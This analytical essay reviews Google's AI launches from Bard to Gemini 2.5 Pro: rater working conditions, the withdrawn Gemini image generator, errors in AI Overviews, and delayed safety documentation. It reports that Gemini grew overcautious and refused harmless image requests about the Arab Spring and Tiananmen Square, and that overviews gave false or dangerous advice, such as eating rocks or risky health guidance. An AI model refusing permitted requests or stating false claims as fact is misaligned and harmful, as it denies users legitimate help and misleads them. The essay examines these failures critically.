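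At its developer conference in May, about seven weeks after Bard first opened, Google ended the waitlist and made the chatbot available in 180 countries and territories, though not yet in the European Union. Senior leaders had reportedly approved a limited launch, but Bard was now available nearly worldwide. Google had collected feedback and improved the underlying model by then, but it had had only seven weeks to learn from the experiment. Its progress report for 2023 included a system card, a short document on the capabilities and limits of a model within a product. The card covered the version of Bard from that December, nine months after the launch.

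### Working at "Bard speed"

Google kept up the pace after the launch. Managers told the Bard team to move at "Bard speed", meaning much faster than the rest of the company, according to The Information. Lawyers could start and finish reviewing a new feature within a day, and feature work that would once have taken a quarter now took a week. The team had grown to several hundred people by then, and the pace startled some of them and invigorated others.

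This is good evidence of faster releases but weaker evidence of greater risk tolerance. Much of the time saved may have been waiting time. Many new features are also small, and a button for exporting text needs less scrutiny than a new model. The Information's account concerns legal review, which would not necessarily cover whether Bard invents facts. But some problems, such as a user coming to depend on a chatbot, only appear over time, and a team that prepares a feature in a week cannot study them before launch. Employees told Bloomberg that they had the same concern about Google's other AI products.

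### The contractors who rated the answers

Google also relied on thousands of outside workers to judge Bard's answers. These "raters", employed by contractors such as Appen and Accenture, compared answers, scored them for qualities such as helpfulness, and looked for false or offensive content. Alba (2023) reported in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that they began receiving AI tasks as early as January. Six said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex as Google competed with OpenAI. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. They had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without special expertise, and documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes.

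Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He later told The Register that raters might get two minutes for a task that needed 15 (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In a statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union, he said an automated system could lock raters out for working too slowly, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. They could hand back a task that was too long, but doing this too often could also get them locked out. Google disputed that an automated system flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and said Appen was responsible for reviewing their performance.

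Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues in June, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the company had punished them for organising, and Appen reinstated them before the end of the month. Google called the dispute a matter between Appen and its workers. Google later ended its contract with Appen, as International Business Times UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development* reported.

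Google's instructions, which Bloomberg published, support part of what the raters said. Raters judging an answer's helpfulness were to check for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer dated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor error because it mattered little to the question of who Jackson was. That is a sensible way to grade helpfulness, but another example concerned the dose of a blood-pressure drug, where a small error could be dangerous.

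Google replied that some raters were judging tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. It also said ratings did not directly change what its models produced. If so, one hurried rater could not put a false claim into Bard, but rushed ratings were still a problem because Google also used them to measure how well its systems worked. If raters lack the time to notice mistakes, a chatbot will appear more accurate than it is, and managers may wrongly believe it is ready.

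The complaints continued after Google replaced Bard with Gemini. Varsha Bansal of The Guardian interviewed ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, for an investigation that Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater, who joined in early 2024, said her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15 within about six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, check and rate an answer of around 500 words. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined in autumn 2024, said managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

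In December 2024 Google stopped letting raters who worked on Gemini skip questions because they lacked the expertise, including questions about health. Raters were told to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had expanded its team of specialist raters from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000, before layoffs in 2025 left about 1,500 raters of all kinds. Google was therefore paying for far more human checking than at Bard's launch, although individual raters said they had less time to do it. In 2025 Google repeated that ratings were one of many measures and did not directly affect its models, and that its suppliers employed the raters. The two newspapers that reported on the raters did not establish whether Google or its contractors had set the time limits, so the evidence linking those limits to competition with OpenAI is mainly the order of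 events.

The raters also said the rules had changed. In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave them new guidelines that let a model repeat slurs, harassment or sexual material a user had typed, as long as it did not produce such content itself. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said answers that had broken the rules a year earlier were now "perfectly permissible". Google said its hate speech policy had not changed. It had already described exceptions in 2023, when it let Bard show or translate offensive material that had educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. The test Sawyer described was broader because it depended on who had typed the words first, not on whether repeating them served a purpose.

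## Gemini's image generator, 2024: warnings, withdrawal and new checks

Google added an image generator to Bard on 1 February 2024, according to *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), its announcement for the Middle East and North Africa. It renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. The generator could make pictures of people from typed descriptions. Google switched off this ability on 22 February, after users had shared images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform. Few people would use an image generator in place of a search engine, so any haste behind this launch probably came from the wider race with OpenAI rather than a fear of losing searches to a rival's image generator.

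Two years earlier, Google had kept its first Imagen model from the public because its pictures showed social stereotypes. According to Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, Imagen's developers had also worried about harassment and misinformation, but competition after ChatGPT had since increased the pressure to release such tools. In October 2023, Google added an image generator to its test of AI in search. Only adults in the United States who had opted in could use it, and only in English (Budaraju, 2023, *New ways to get inspired with generative AI in Search*). Sixteen weeks later, Google added an image generator to its main chatbot without the opt-in requirement, so it had been more careful with search, where it had the most trust to lose.

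### Who reviewed products in early 2024

Google had just broken up its responsible innovation team. Most of the staff moved in January to trust and safety, which Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* places within the global affairs division. Kent Walker ran that division and had reportedly pressed Google's senior reviewers to move faster after ChatGPT's launch. But the team may well have finished reviewing the image generator before the move, so the timing alone does not show that the reorganisation weakened its work.

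In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous source said reviewers had little power. They could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse. Requests for review arrived through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadline, and some went to people without a technical background. The source also said that after the review team moved into compliance, it began to assess the risk to Google's business instead of the effect on users, as some members had feared. Google replied that these were old claims from one former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products. Most of the account concerns Bard, so it is weak evidence about the image generator.

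SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that Google had let Gemini generate images of people only after multiple internal reviews, but had not tested all the ways the feature might go wrong. No company could test them all, so it is more useful to ask whether Google missed something obvious.

Google announced the departure of its chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, in June, too late to have affected the February launch. *Google's top privacy officer departs as company restructures regulatory teams* (Miller, 2024) reported that Google did not plan to replace him. This mattered because every project had to pass a privacy review. A spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *Google's Privacy Chief To Exit* said the changes would increase the number of people working on regulatory compliance.

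### What the testers warned about

Before the image model's release, some employees tested it without its usual safeguards. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarised what former staff later told WIRED about the results. The testers asked for more time to fix problems, such as the model's tendency to produce dark-skinned people in response to the word "rapist". They also urged the product team to stop users from generating people at all, fearing that the model would depict some of them insensitively, but Google launched the feature with people included.

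The testers had feared racist stereotypes, but users found that the tool added diversity where it was inaccurate. It drew a Black woman as a US founding father, a woman as pope, and people of colour as US senators in the 1800s. Sometimes it would not draw white people at all. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the images in circulation, but Google acknowledged the problem.

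### How an instruction to diversify can falsify history

Gemini rewrote the user's request and passed the new version to Imagen 2, a separate model that made the image. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* attributed the fault to the rewriting. Google had shown users a harmless form of this step in its October search test, where a request for a capybara in a chef's hat cooking breakfast became a photorealistic scene in a forest, with bacon on the grill.

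Rewriting users' requests can also correct a bias. Image models learn from pictures that over-represent some groups, and without a correction they tend to draw light-skinned men. A developer can collect more varied training pictures, which is slow and expensive, or add a few words to each request. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Gemini added words calling for diversity to requests and that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had done the same.

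If the rewriting step adds "of various ethnicities" to every request for a picture of people, a request for "people walking their dogs" gives a more representative set of pictures, but one for "German soldiers in 1943" gives a false set because the added words contradict the history that the user left unstated. Tom's Guide thought that Gemini had applied an instruction meant for everyday scenes to every picture of people, although Google had not confirmed the hidden instructions.

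Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this effect in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, another image model. They could not include Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people. They compiled 756 records of groups who took part in historical events, using Wikipedia to establish the race or gender of those involved. They then asked each model for a picture of every group, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups", and used software to classify the faces. One of their scores for race was:

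accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) ÷ 7

The software recognised seven racial groups. If an event involved only white people and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, the model has correctly shown one group and left out four, so it scores 5 out of 7, or 71%.

DALL-E 3 averaged 65% on plain requests and 57% with the diversity phrase. The score rose to 69%, even with the phrase, when a language model first looked up the event in Wikipedia and added the facts to the request. A short instruction applied to every request can therefore make historical pictures less accurate, and checking the facts first can reverse the loss. But the drop was only eight percentage points, much smaller than Gemini's pictures would suggest. Gemini's instructions may have been stronger, or users may have shared only its worst results.

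On 23 February, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He did not say whether the tuning meant extra training or added instructions. He also wrote that, separately, the model had become far more cautious "over time" than Google intended and refused harmless requests. The same day, the Associated Press found that Gemini would not make images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. If the caution did grow over time, a single round of tests before the launch could have missed it.

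Raghavan, who also ran search, stressed that Gemini was separate from it and recommended Google Search for reliable information on current events. He could not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press that he was disappointed by this disclaimer and that accurate or inoffensive pictures should be "a fairly low bar" for a company with Google's data.

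### A suspension of six months

Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people 21 days after making them available. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, named Elon Musk among the critics who called the company "woke". Musk owned a rival AI company and X, the social network where much of the outrage began. Alphabet lost about $90 billion in market value, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*, attributed to the backlash.

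Google expected to fix the problem quickly. On 26 February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said pictures of people would return in the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon*. A few days later Brin said Gemini should already be at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested. But Google did not announce the feature's return until 28 August, 188 days after suspending it.

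Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would use a newer model, Imagen 3, and go first to paying subscribers and business customers, starting in English. Google would not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google had clearly become more cautious about pictures of people, since it kept the feature off for months after Brin reported a large improvement and then limited its release.

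### Which of the promised changes outsiders can check

Pichai wrote to staff on 27 February that Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias. Albergotti (2024) published the memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. In it, Pichai promised changes to Google's structure, product guidelines, launch procedures and testing, which would include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a product fail. Pichai reported on progress in April in a longer note to staff, *Building for our AI future*.

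| Promise in February | What Google later reported | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Structural changes | Responsible AI staff in Google Research moved to Google DeepMind, and other responsibility teams moved to trust and safety | Journalists had independently reported a move to trust and safety, but it began before the failure |
| Improved launch procedures | In April Google was "standardizing launch requirements" for AI features | Very little, because Pichai did not list the requirements or say who could enforce them |
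| Stronger tests and red-teaming | Google increased its investment in both, and improved its test sets before pictures of people returned | The August announcement gave no results |
| Updated product guidelines | Google set "clear product principles" and named the pictures it would not allow | Users could try a forbidden request |

The six-month suspension and the limits on the restored feature are the strongest evidence of change. The new launch procedures may have mattered more, since they would apply to every AI feature, but the evidence for them comes from Google's own statements. Pichai also presented the April reorganisation as a way to "work better and faster". Moving responsible AI staff closer to the people who build models could help them catch problems early but also make it harder for them to object.

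Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work* (2024) reported on 1 March that Google was cutting fewer than ten people from a trust and safety group of about 250. In the same week, a manager asked for volunteers to stand by over the weekend for "rapid adversarial testing" of Gemini. The cuts did not affect group members who worked directly on Gemini. Google said it had long planned the cuts and that the reorganisation would eventually let it add trust and safety roles. One of Bloomberg's sources said the wider team's workload was already overwhelming.

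The promised checks did not prevent the errors in AI Overviews three months after the image failure. Either the new requirements were not yet in force or they did not cover that kind of mistake. The newsletter Big Technology found that by late 2025 Google was moving faster and making fewer mistakes, and that insiders credited the tone of Pichai's memo and his reorganisation. Better models could have produced the same improvement.

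### Too little testing or too much correction

Google's leaders gave different explanations for the failure. Brin said it was "mostly due to not thorough testing". Hassabis called the feature "well-intended" but said Google had applied it "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*. Raghavan likewise wrote that the model had overcompensated. These explanations are compatible, since overcorrection produced the false pictures and the lack of testing meant that the public found them before Google fixed them.

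Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available". He was guessing from outside Google. Still, anyone who asked for images of a few well-known historical groups had a good chance of finding the fault, and users found it within three weeks.

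More testing time might not have prevented the failure, however. The testers were looking for stereotypes, and they were using a model without its usual safeguards, so the correction that caused the failure may not have been active. With another month, they might have found more stereotypes and asked for a stronger correction. Their other request, to block pictures of people, would have prevented the failure whatever its cause. Google had imposed the same limit on its own staff in 2022.

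The failure also counts against the strongest claim in the Fox Business article, that Google's leaders had decided they no longer cared about fairness or bias, because a company that had stopped caring would not have tuned its product so heavily against bias. Google seems to have believed that it had dealt with the stereotypes that delayed Imagen's release, and it released a correction that it had not tested well enough. It took a different kind of risk with Bard, which it knew gave false answers and launched with a warning.

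Albergotti thought the episode showed how fast Google was developing products under pressure from the AI race. The testers' request for more time is the best evidence that haste affected this launch, though it comes from former employees speaking a year later. No published account gives a deadline for the image generator, as WIRED's did for Bard, or shows that a manager refused the extra time because of a rival.

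## AI Overviews, 2023–2024: a year of testing, then a launch to everyone

### The opt-in test

Google moved more slowly with its search engine than with Bard. In May 2023, the month it opened Bard to most of the world, it began testing AI-written summaries above its search results under the name Search Generative Experience (SGE). Google's paper *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023) says that people had to sign up through Search Labs, a programme for trying unfinished search features. At first only people in the United States could join, and only in English. By October, when Venkatachary updated the paper, Google had added Japan and India.

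The paper describes several limits on what SGE would write. For topics such as health and finance, where bad information does the most damage, Google wanted stronger sources and trained the models to add warnings where appropriate. It designed SGE to give no answer on dangerous subjects, or where the web held too little reliable information, which Google calls a "data void". It also kept the writing rather dry, because it had found that conversational answers contained more errors, and that its human evaluators trusted them more and noticed fewer of their mistakes. Choosing accuracy over appeal is good evidence of caution, because easy conversation was much of what had drawn people to ChatGPT.

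An early test by Search Engine Land, *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience*, found that SGE often declined to answer medical and financial questions, and sometimes asked whether the user wanted an AI answer before writing one. A warning above each summary read "Info quality may vary." Later in 2023, when Google opened SGE to American teenagers, it admitted in *How we're responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search* that SGE could appear to confirm a false claim in a user's question, even when the pages it linked to were reliable.

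### The launch of 14 May 2024

On 14 May 2024 Google renamed the summaries AI Overviews and began showing them by default in the United States. In *Generative AI in Search*, Elizabeth Reid (2024), who had become head of search in March, expected hundreds of millions of people to have access that week and more than a billion by the end of the year. Users could not opt out, according to a CNBC report that EMEA Tribune (2024) reposted, though for the first two weeks Google showed the summaries only to signed-in users.

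Judged by timing alone, AI Overviews was a careful release. Google launched it 531 days after ChatGPT's launch and about a year after testing began. By comparison, Bard's waitlist lasted seven weeks, and Google later tested AI Mode, a conversational version of search, for only eleven weeks.

Within days, users were sharing false and absurd answers from Google's summaries. The answers included advice to put glue in pizza and eat at least one rock a day, and a claim that Barack Obama was the first Muslim president of the United States.

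### How Google makes an overview, and how two jokes got in

An overview differs from a chatbot's answer because the model writes it from web pages that Google has just looked up. As Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes it, the process has roughly four parts:

1. Google's systems decide whether a summary would add anything to the ordinary results, and whether they can be confident of its quality. If not, the user sees only the usual results.
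2. The ranking systems look for relevant, reliable pages in Google's index of the web.
3. A version of Gemini customised for search writes a summary supported by those pages.
4. The summary appears with links, so that the user can check it.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, liken this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from retrieved documents instead of relying only on what it learned in training. They add that Google does not publish its criteria for when an overview appears.

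Google made two mistakes in answering the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had written seriously about the subject, so Google should have shown no summary. Its systems also retrieved a joke from the satirical newspaper The Onion, which a geological software company had republished on its website, and the model repeated the joke's advice. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that overviews were recommending one to three rocks a day.

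How to keep cheese on a pizza was a more ordinary question, and the error there came from the choice of source. *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024) traced the advice to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce to an 11-year-old joke, worded almost identically, on the discussion site Reddit. Google values forums because people describe their own experience there, but a post that closely matches a question can still be a joke.

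Morris also reported an error that the model introduced when writing the overview. When someone asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the overview stated that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005. The university's page listed graduates who shared a name with a president, and the model mistook them for the presidents.

In a Google blog post on 30 May, Reid wrote that overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, in the way other AI products might. Linking a summary to real pages reduces invention, but it also passes on those pages' errors. Copied advice to put glue in pizza sauce is no more useful to a reader than invented advice.

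### Why a year of testing missed the faults

Reid wrote that Google had tested the feature extensively before launch. Staff had tried to make it fail, evaluated it on samples of typical searches and run it on some real search traffic. But Reid argued that nothing was quite like having millions of people use it for new kinds of search. Reid said practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and some people were now typing nonsense to get a bad answer.

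The arithmetic of rare errors supports part of this. If a fault affects a share *p* of searches, the chance that a random sample of *n* searches contains at least one example is:

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one search in 100,000, Google has about a 10% chance of seeing it in a sample of 10,000 searches. After launch, a billion searches would produce about 10,000 examples, and the fault would become public if a user shared one of them.

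However, Google had far more than a sample of 10,000. It said people had used the summaries "billions of times" in Search Labs. At the rate in the example, each billion uses would have produced about 10,000 bad answers. Google may not have noticed them, since it would learn of an error only if somebody reported it or a rater happened to check that answer. Volunteers who had signed up for an experiment also had less reason to publicise a silly result than people who found one at the top of an ordinary search.

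Google had also changed the models behind the product. In 2023, SGE ran on a mixture of models that included MUM and PaLM 2, while Reid credited the May 2024 launch to "a new Gemini model customized for Google Search". Reid did not say when Google had made the change. If it came late, much of the year's testing was on a different system, and Google had tested the one it released for well under twelve months.

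The unfamiliar searches explain less than Reid suggested, because Google had known about these types of fault for a year. In May 2023, Venkatachary had described data voids and listed cases in which SGE found a suitable page but slightly misread it. Yet in June 2024, according to CNBC, Reid told staff that going live had helped teams find issues such as data voids. Google had already built a protection against the problem, but it failed. It is unknown whether anyone at Google had measured how often it failed.

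Platformer argued that many of the searches were not strange. People often ask how to get cheese to stick to pizza or what religion a president was, and the older search engine handled such questions well. Google could have limited overviews to a few subjects at first, as it had limited Bard by country and number of users. This criticism is stronger than the complaint that Google should have foreseen every silly question, because a narrower launch would have contained the errors that no test could find.

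At the company-wide meeting in June, Reid defended the decision to launch. According to the recording that CNBC obtained, Reid told staff that Google should not "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems". Reid said the company should take risks thoughtfully, "act with urgency" and fix problems as it found them. CNBC concluded that Google had grown more willing to accept mistakes, and contrasted Reid's remarks with what Jeff Dean had told staff in December 2022.

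That reading seems right, because Dean had given the risk of error as a reason to wait, while Reid treated it as something to fix after release. Reid was speaking after an embarrassing launch and had staff morale to think about, so her remarks don't prove that Google had applied this standard in May. But she was the head of search, and she was telling staff what to do next time.

### What Google changed afterwards

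Google made more than a dozen technical changes by the end of May. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and user posts, and stopped showing overviews for some searches where they had not helped. It also added restrictions for health searches. Reid complained of fake screenshots too, and wrote that overviews condoning smoking in pregnancy or leaving dogs in hot cars had never appeared.

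BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software, found evidence of at least one of these changes. Links to Reddit in the overviews it tracked fell by 86% during June, and links to Quora, another site where users answer questions, fell by more than 99%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*.

The glue advice was harder to remove. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that The Verge asked Google how much glue to put on pizza and received the same recommendation, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no overview appeared.

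### How often overviews appeared

Outsiders can gauge how far Google held the feature back by the trigger rate, the share of searches that show an overview. BrightEdge found AI answers on 84% of the searches it tracked during the SGE test, but on only 15% two weeks after the launch. Roytburg presented the drop as a quiet retreat while Google was publicly defending the product.

However, Google had decided to show fewer AI answers before the public found and ridiculed the worst of them. Gouyet, writing for BrightEdge, dated the start of the decline in overviews to April. On 19 May, four days before Morris's article about the glue, 9to5Google (2024) remarked that overviews seemed less common than in the test.

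Gouyet's explanation makes the fall from 84% to 15% weaker evidence of caution. During the test, BrightEdge's count included many results pages that only offered to write a summary if the user clicked a button. Google then removed nearly all of these offers, which by itself accounted for the fall. Summaries that appeared without a click remained about as common as before.

The audience had also grown enormously. In an example with invented numbers, suppose 5 million people in the test each made four searches a day:

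5 million × 4 × 84% = 16.8 million AI answers or offers a day

If 200 million people then make four searches a day, and 27% of searches show an overview:

200 million × 4 × 27% = 216 million overviews a day

The trigger rate falls by two-thirds, but people see almost 13 times as many AI answers.

BrightEdge put the rate at 27% at launch and 11% by early June, according to Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results*, which relayed a WIRED report. By the end of June it was 7%. This second decline followed the public errors and fits the restrictions Reid had announced, so Google probably became more careful in response to the errors. Cost may also have contributed, since each answer takes a lot of computing power, according to heise online's *Google AI Overview is displayed less and less frequently*.

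Google disputed BrightEdge's figures, saying they came from a narrow set of searches that did not represent Google's traffic. BrightEdge's reports are also hard to reconcile with each other. *One Year Into Google AI Overviews* put the rate at just over 11% and called this a 22% increase since the debut, which implies a starting rate of about 9%, not 27%. The direction of the changes in 2024 is more reliable than any single percentage.

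BrightEdge's breakdown by subject suggests that usefulness guided Google's cuts to AI answers at least as much as risk did. Between January and May 2024, the share of searches with an AI answer fell from 36% to less than 1% for restaurants and from 30% to less than 1% for travel, Goodwin reported in *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries*. Health searches fell only from 76% to 63% and remained the most likely to show an overview. Yet bad medical advice does far more harm than a bad restaurant tip, and Prabhakar Raghavan had told a court in October 2023 that Google was holding back AI answers on medical questions. Gouyet suspected that Google felt safer with health because it could draw on respected sources such as the Mayo Clinic. Restaurant and travel searches already had maps and listings, to which a summary added little.

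A year after launch, BrightEdge found overviews on nearly 90% of health searches, Search Engine Land reported. Other trackers have since reported very different rates. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of trending searches in spring 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports a rate of 97.0% for 499 searches in English. The tracking company Peec AI found overviews on 86.7% of more than 500,000 commercial searches in April 2026, up from 56.9% a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel*. In its 2025 report, BrightEdge had found them on only 4% of online shopping searches. The choice of searches can evidently affect the measured rate more than any change Google makes.

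### What "one in 7 million" counts

The one safety figure in Reid's post of 30 May was that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. Google repeated the figure to CNBC alongside its statement that the "vast majority" of overviews were accurate, but the figure does not measure accuracy.

Google's violation rate counts answers that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. An overview saying Andrew Jackson graduated in 2005 is false but would probably break none of them. If 7 million different searches produced 350,000 wrong but harmless answers and one obscene answer, Google could report one violation in 7 million, even though 5% of the answers were wrong.

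Counting unique queries also leaves out how many people saw each answer. If a million people type the same question and get the same dangerous advice, the query counts once. The figure covers only the violations that Google found. Reid did not say how many overviews staff had checked, or whether the answers about rocks and glue counted as violations.

Reid wrote that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google had long placed above its results. She gave no error rate for either.

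### Independent tests of accuracy

Outside researchers began to fill this gap in 2025. Oumi, a start-up that builds software for detecting false statements by AI, ran the most widely reported test at the request of The New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains the method. Xu and colleagues checked whether the linked pages supported what the overviews stated. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cover health topics.

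| Test | Searches | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 real searches on baby care and pregnancy | 11% of overviews contained medical safeguards |
| Webb | Factual questions with known answers, early 2026; 1,609 overviews assessed | 91% gave the correct answer; 39% were correct and fully supported by their links |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, March–April 2026 | Linked pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims |
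| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | Overviews earned 38.2% of the points in doctors' marking schemes |

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test AI models. Oumi saved each overview and the passages it linked to, then used one AI model to judge whether the answer was right and another to judge whether the passages supported it. A person checked a small sample of these judgements. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of answers were correct in a first round in October 2025, before Google moved overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and 91% were correct in February.

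The improvement is less certain than it appears from those two figures. Webb could compare only 158 questions across both rounds, and accuracy on those rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers. On the same questions, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, so the newer model's links were less useful for checking its answers.

Google objected that SimpleQA did not resemble what people search for and contained some wrong answers, and said it preferred a corrected version made by its own researchers. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That answers the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about what people search for. Searches for the weather or a shop's opening hours are much easier to answer, so 9% probably overstates the error rate for everyday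 searches. But Oumi marked only the answer to the question, so an overview could count as correct even if it got other details wrong.

A claim's truth is also separate from whether the linked page supports it. The advice to eat rocks would have passed a test of support, since it matched the page it came from. Results also varied between tests. Webb found that a third of claims lacked support, three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Oumi compared each claim with the exact passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues collected the full text of the pages, which made support easier to find. Even with the full text, the linked pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of claims.

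### From a small rate to a large number

As with Bard, the number of errors depends on how much people use the product:

false overviews = searches × trigger rate × error rate

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gave a total of up to 225 billion false summaries a year. That is the result if half of all searches show an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong:

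5 trillion × 50% × 9% = 225 billion a year, or about 600 million a day

The 13.7% trigger rate that Xu and colleagues measured gives a much lower total:

5 trillion × 13.7% × 9% ≈ 62 billion a year, or about 170 million a day

If ordinary searches are easier than Oumi's questions and only 1% of overviews are wrong, the total falls to about 19 million a day. Nobody outside Google knows the true rates, so these totals are all estimates. Even at the lowest total, tens of millions of people could receive a false answer every two or three days, though most of those answers would be about minor matters.

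Google now warns under each overview that AI responses may include mistakes. During the SGE test, the warning appeared above the answer.

### Health answers in 2026

Errors about health matter more, and the 2026 evidence on them is the least favourable to Google. In January, Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that a Guardian investigation had found false and misleading medical advice in overviews. Experts called one answer about liver test results "dangerous". Google then removed the overviews for two searches for the normal range of liver blood tests and liver function tests, as Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed.

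Slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still bring up an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. In 2024, Reid had written that Google made changes that helped with many searches at once, rather than only fixing them one by one. In this case it seems to have fixed them one by one, at least at first. Google told reporters that it did not comment on individual removals and acted when overviews lacked context or broke its policies.

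Agnoli and colleagues tested health answers on a much larger scale, using questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test. Doctors had written a marking scheme for each question that gave points for what a good answer should include and deducted points for harmful or misleading advice. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions. The overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the doctors had anticipated a particular false or dangerous claim, 22.2% of overviews contained it.

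These scores probably understate how well overviews handle a typical health search. HealthBench consists of conversations written to test chatbots, and half of the questions the researchers used were at least 31 words long. A short summary will miss many points that a doctor would want in a full consultation. An AI model also marked the answers, although it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than doctors agreed with one another. The short format does less to explain the 22.2% figure, because a short answer can still avoid dangerous advice.

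Hu and colleagues found medical safeguards in 11% of AI Overviews and only 7% of featured snippets, so on this measure Google's AI answers were slightly better than the extracts they often replaced. But Google had set itself a higher standard in 2023, when it described a disclaimer for health answers that told people not to rely on them for medical advice.

Google had also promised stronger sources for such questions. Agnoli and colleagues grouped their questions by how much harm a poor answer could do, and found no links in 6.4% of the overviews for low-risk questions and 17.6% of those for high-risk ones. When overviews did include links, the linked pages did not always support the advice. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the linked pages.

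## Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025: a model released before its safety documentation

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing any safety test results. It called the release "experimental", much as it had called Bard an experiment two years earlier. Outsiders rely on developers to publish these results because the public cannot easily check whether a model would help somebody plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whereas anyone could see that an AI Overview recommending glue was wrong.

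### How long the documents took

Within days, Google opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap", TIME reported. The first public document on the model's safety was Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), about six pages long and dated 16 April. Google added the results of its tests for severe dangers on 28 April and published a technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family in June. The model reached general availability, the stage at which Google treats a model as a finished product, on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page.

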